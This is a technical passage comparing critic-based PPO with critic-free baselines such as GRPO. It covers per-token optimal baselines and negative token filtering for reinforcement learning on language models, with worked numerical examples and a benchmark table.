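The most direct comparison of critic-free baselines with a critic comes from outside language modelling. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO on five standard simulations with versions that replace the critic's forecasts with simpler baselines, including the batch mean (with and without scaling), a running average of past returns and GRPO's group normalisation, or with no baseline.

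The critic-free versions performed about as well as one another, even one that subtracted a random number. PPO with its critic did much better on four tasks: swinging up a jointed arm, driving a car up a hill, and controlling two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. On the fifth task, balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), the critic-free versions often did better.

The CartPole result is weak evidence against critics. PPO frequently reached the maximum score of 500 and then got worse, which de Oliveira and colleagues attribute to too many updates. They had not tuned PPO's settings for the task.

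PPO's lead on the other tasks has causes besides the critic. PPO discounted later rewards with $\gamma=0.99$, while the critic-free versions used $\gamma=1$. On HalfCheetah, no critic-free version learned with $\gamma=1$, but GRPO made progress with $\gamma=0.9$. PPO could also update after 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations, while the critic-free versions waited for complete episodes. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so in a million steps PPO made about 977 rounds of updates and the others made 125.

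These tasks resemble text generation only loosely. The policies start untrained, while a language model already assigns much of its probability to sensible responses. GRPO's groups combined episodes with different random starting states, so its baseline was closer to a batch mean than to an average over responses to one prompt. This is probably why small groups usually worked better than large ones.

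Many control tasks give a reward at every step. A whole-episode advantage then credits an action with rewards that arrived before it, which only adds noise. This cannot happen when the only reward comes at the end, as in most text tasks. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that final rewards, clear endings and strong pretrained policies explain why critic-free methods work for language models. A 50-turn agent task in a changing environment is more like the control tasks than answering one mathematics question is.

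### A separate baseline for each token position

A critic-free method can also let the baseline vary within a response. *GR2PO* (2026) does this for robots, with a group baseline for each time step. For language models, Li and colleagues derived the Optimal Token Baseline, which extends the score-weighted baseline for whole responses. At token position $t$ it is

$$B_t^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[W_t\,G_t]}{\mathbb{E}[W_t]},\qquad W_t=\sum_{j\le t}\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})\big\|^2,$$

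where $G_t$ is the reward still to come. With a single reward at the end, $G_t$ is just $r$. The weight $W_t$ adds up the squared score lengths of all tokens so far. In practice, the method estimates these lengths from output probabilities and replaces the expectations with averages over the group. Only responses that reach position $t$ count.

Suppose a group contains one success and one failure, with accumulated weights of 10 and 30 after 100 tokens. The baseline is 10/40 = 0.25, so the success has an advantage of 0.75 and the failure −0.25. If the weights after 600 tokens are 60 and 40, the baseline is 0.6 and the advantages are 0.40 and −0.60.

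The advantage now varies by token, but it doesn't reflect whether a particular step was right. All failures in a group get the same advantage at a given position. With rewards of 0 and 1, that advantage is never positive, so the correct steps in the worked solution would still receive a penalty.

The derivation is less exact than the name suggests. If the score vectors of different tokens are orthogonal, the gradient variance splits into one term per token, and each token's best weight is the squared length of its own score vector. Li and colleagues tried this per-token weight, but the accumulated weight gave more stable training and higher scores. They also include the response's own reward in the practical baseline, which they acknowledge causes a small bias.

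The table gives peak accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-8B-Base without tools and Qwen2.5-7B with Python.

| Test | GRPO | Score-weighted, whole response | Optimal Token Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, no tools | 31.35 | 33.13 | 37.29 |
| AIME 2025, no tools | 25.31 | 30.10 | 30.31 |
| AMC 2023, no tools | 80.86 | 80.55 | 85.08 |
| AIME 2024, Python | 27.60 | 30.63 | 41.46 |
| AIME 2025, Python | 18.54 | 21.15 | 28.13 |
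| AMC 2023, Python | 59.45 | 62.50 | 79.45 |

With Python, the token baseline led the whole-response version by 7 to 17 points. It had a smaller lead over SimpleTIR, which discards invalid attempts at tool use and scored 37.91, 26.67 and 71.25 on the same three tests. Much of the benefit probably came from longer stable training, since the competing runs collapsed. Groups of four responses performed about as well as groups of 32 and used roughly two thirds fewer tokens in total. The comparison did not include PPO, so it does not show whether the token baseline can match a good critic.

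### False penalties and the role of the group

*Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR* (Wu, Ma et al., 2026) argues that a group does more than estimate a baseline, and that its underlying function is to prevent false penalties on failed responses.

The worked solution shows how this could happen. Suppose the policy samples five responses to the equation, all five start with the same correct expansion, and three succeed. The group mean is 0.6, so each success has an advantage of 0.4 and each failure −0.6. The update to the shared first step adds three terms weighted by 0.4 and two weighted by −0.6, which cancel exactly. With one response per prompt, even if the baseline is a perfect forecast of 0.6, a failure adds a term weighted by −0.6, and no other response to that prompt offsets it in the same batch. The comparison of baselines by mean squared advantage doesn't capture this noise, because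 it doesn't account for how the score vectors of different responses overlap.

Wu and colleagues propose negative token filtering, which leaves some tokens of failed responses out of the update. They applied it to two methods that compute advantages over the batch, and found that it stabilized training with one response per prompt. The filtered methods performed similarly to group-based methods on reasoning and better on agent tasks. With filtering, success rates reached 90.5% on ALFWorld tasks like those in training, 86.3% on less familiar ones, and 74.1% on WebShop.

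Filtering introduces bias. If a filter counts a token when the response succeeds but not when it fails, the update tends to make that token more probable whether or not it contributed to the success. A critic with accurate forecasts would avoid both this bias and the false penalty, but in practice one must choose between a filter's bias and a learned critic's errors.
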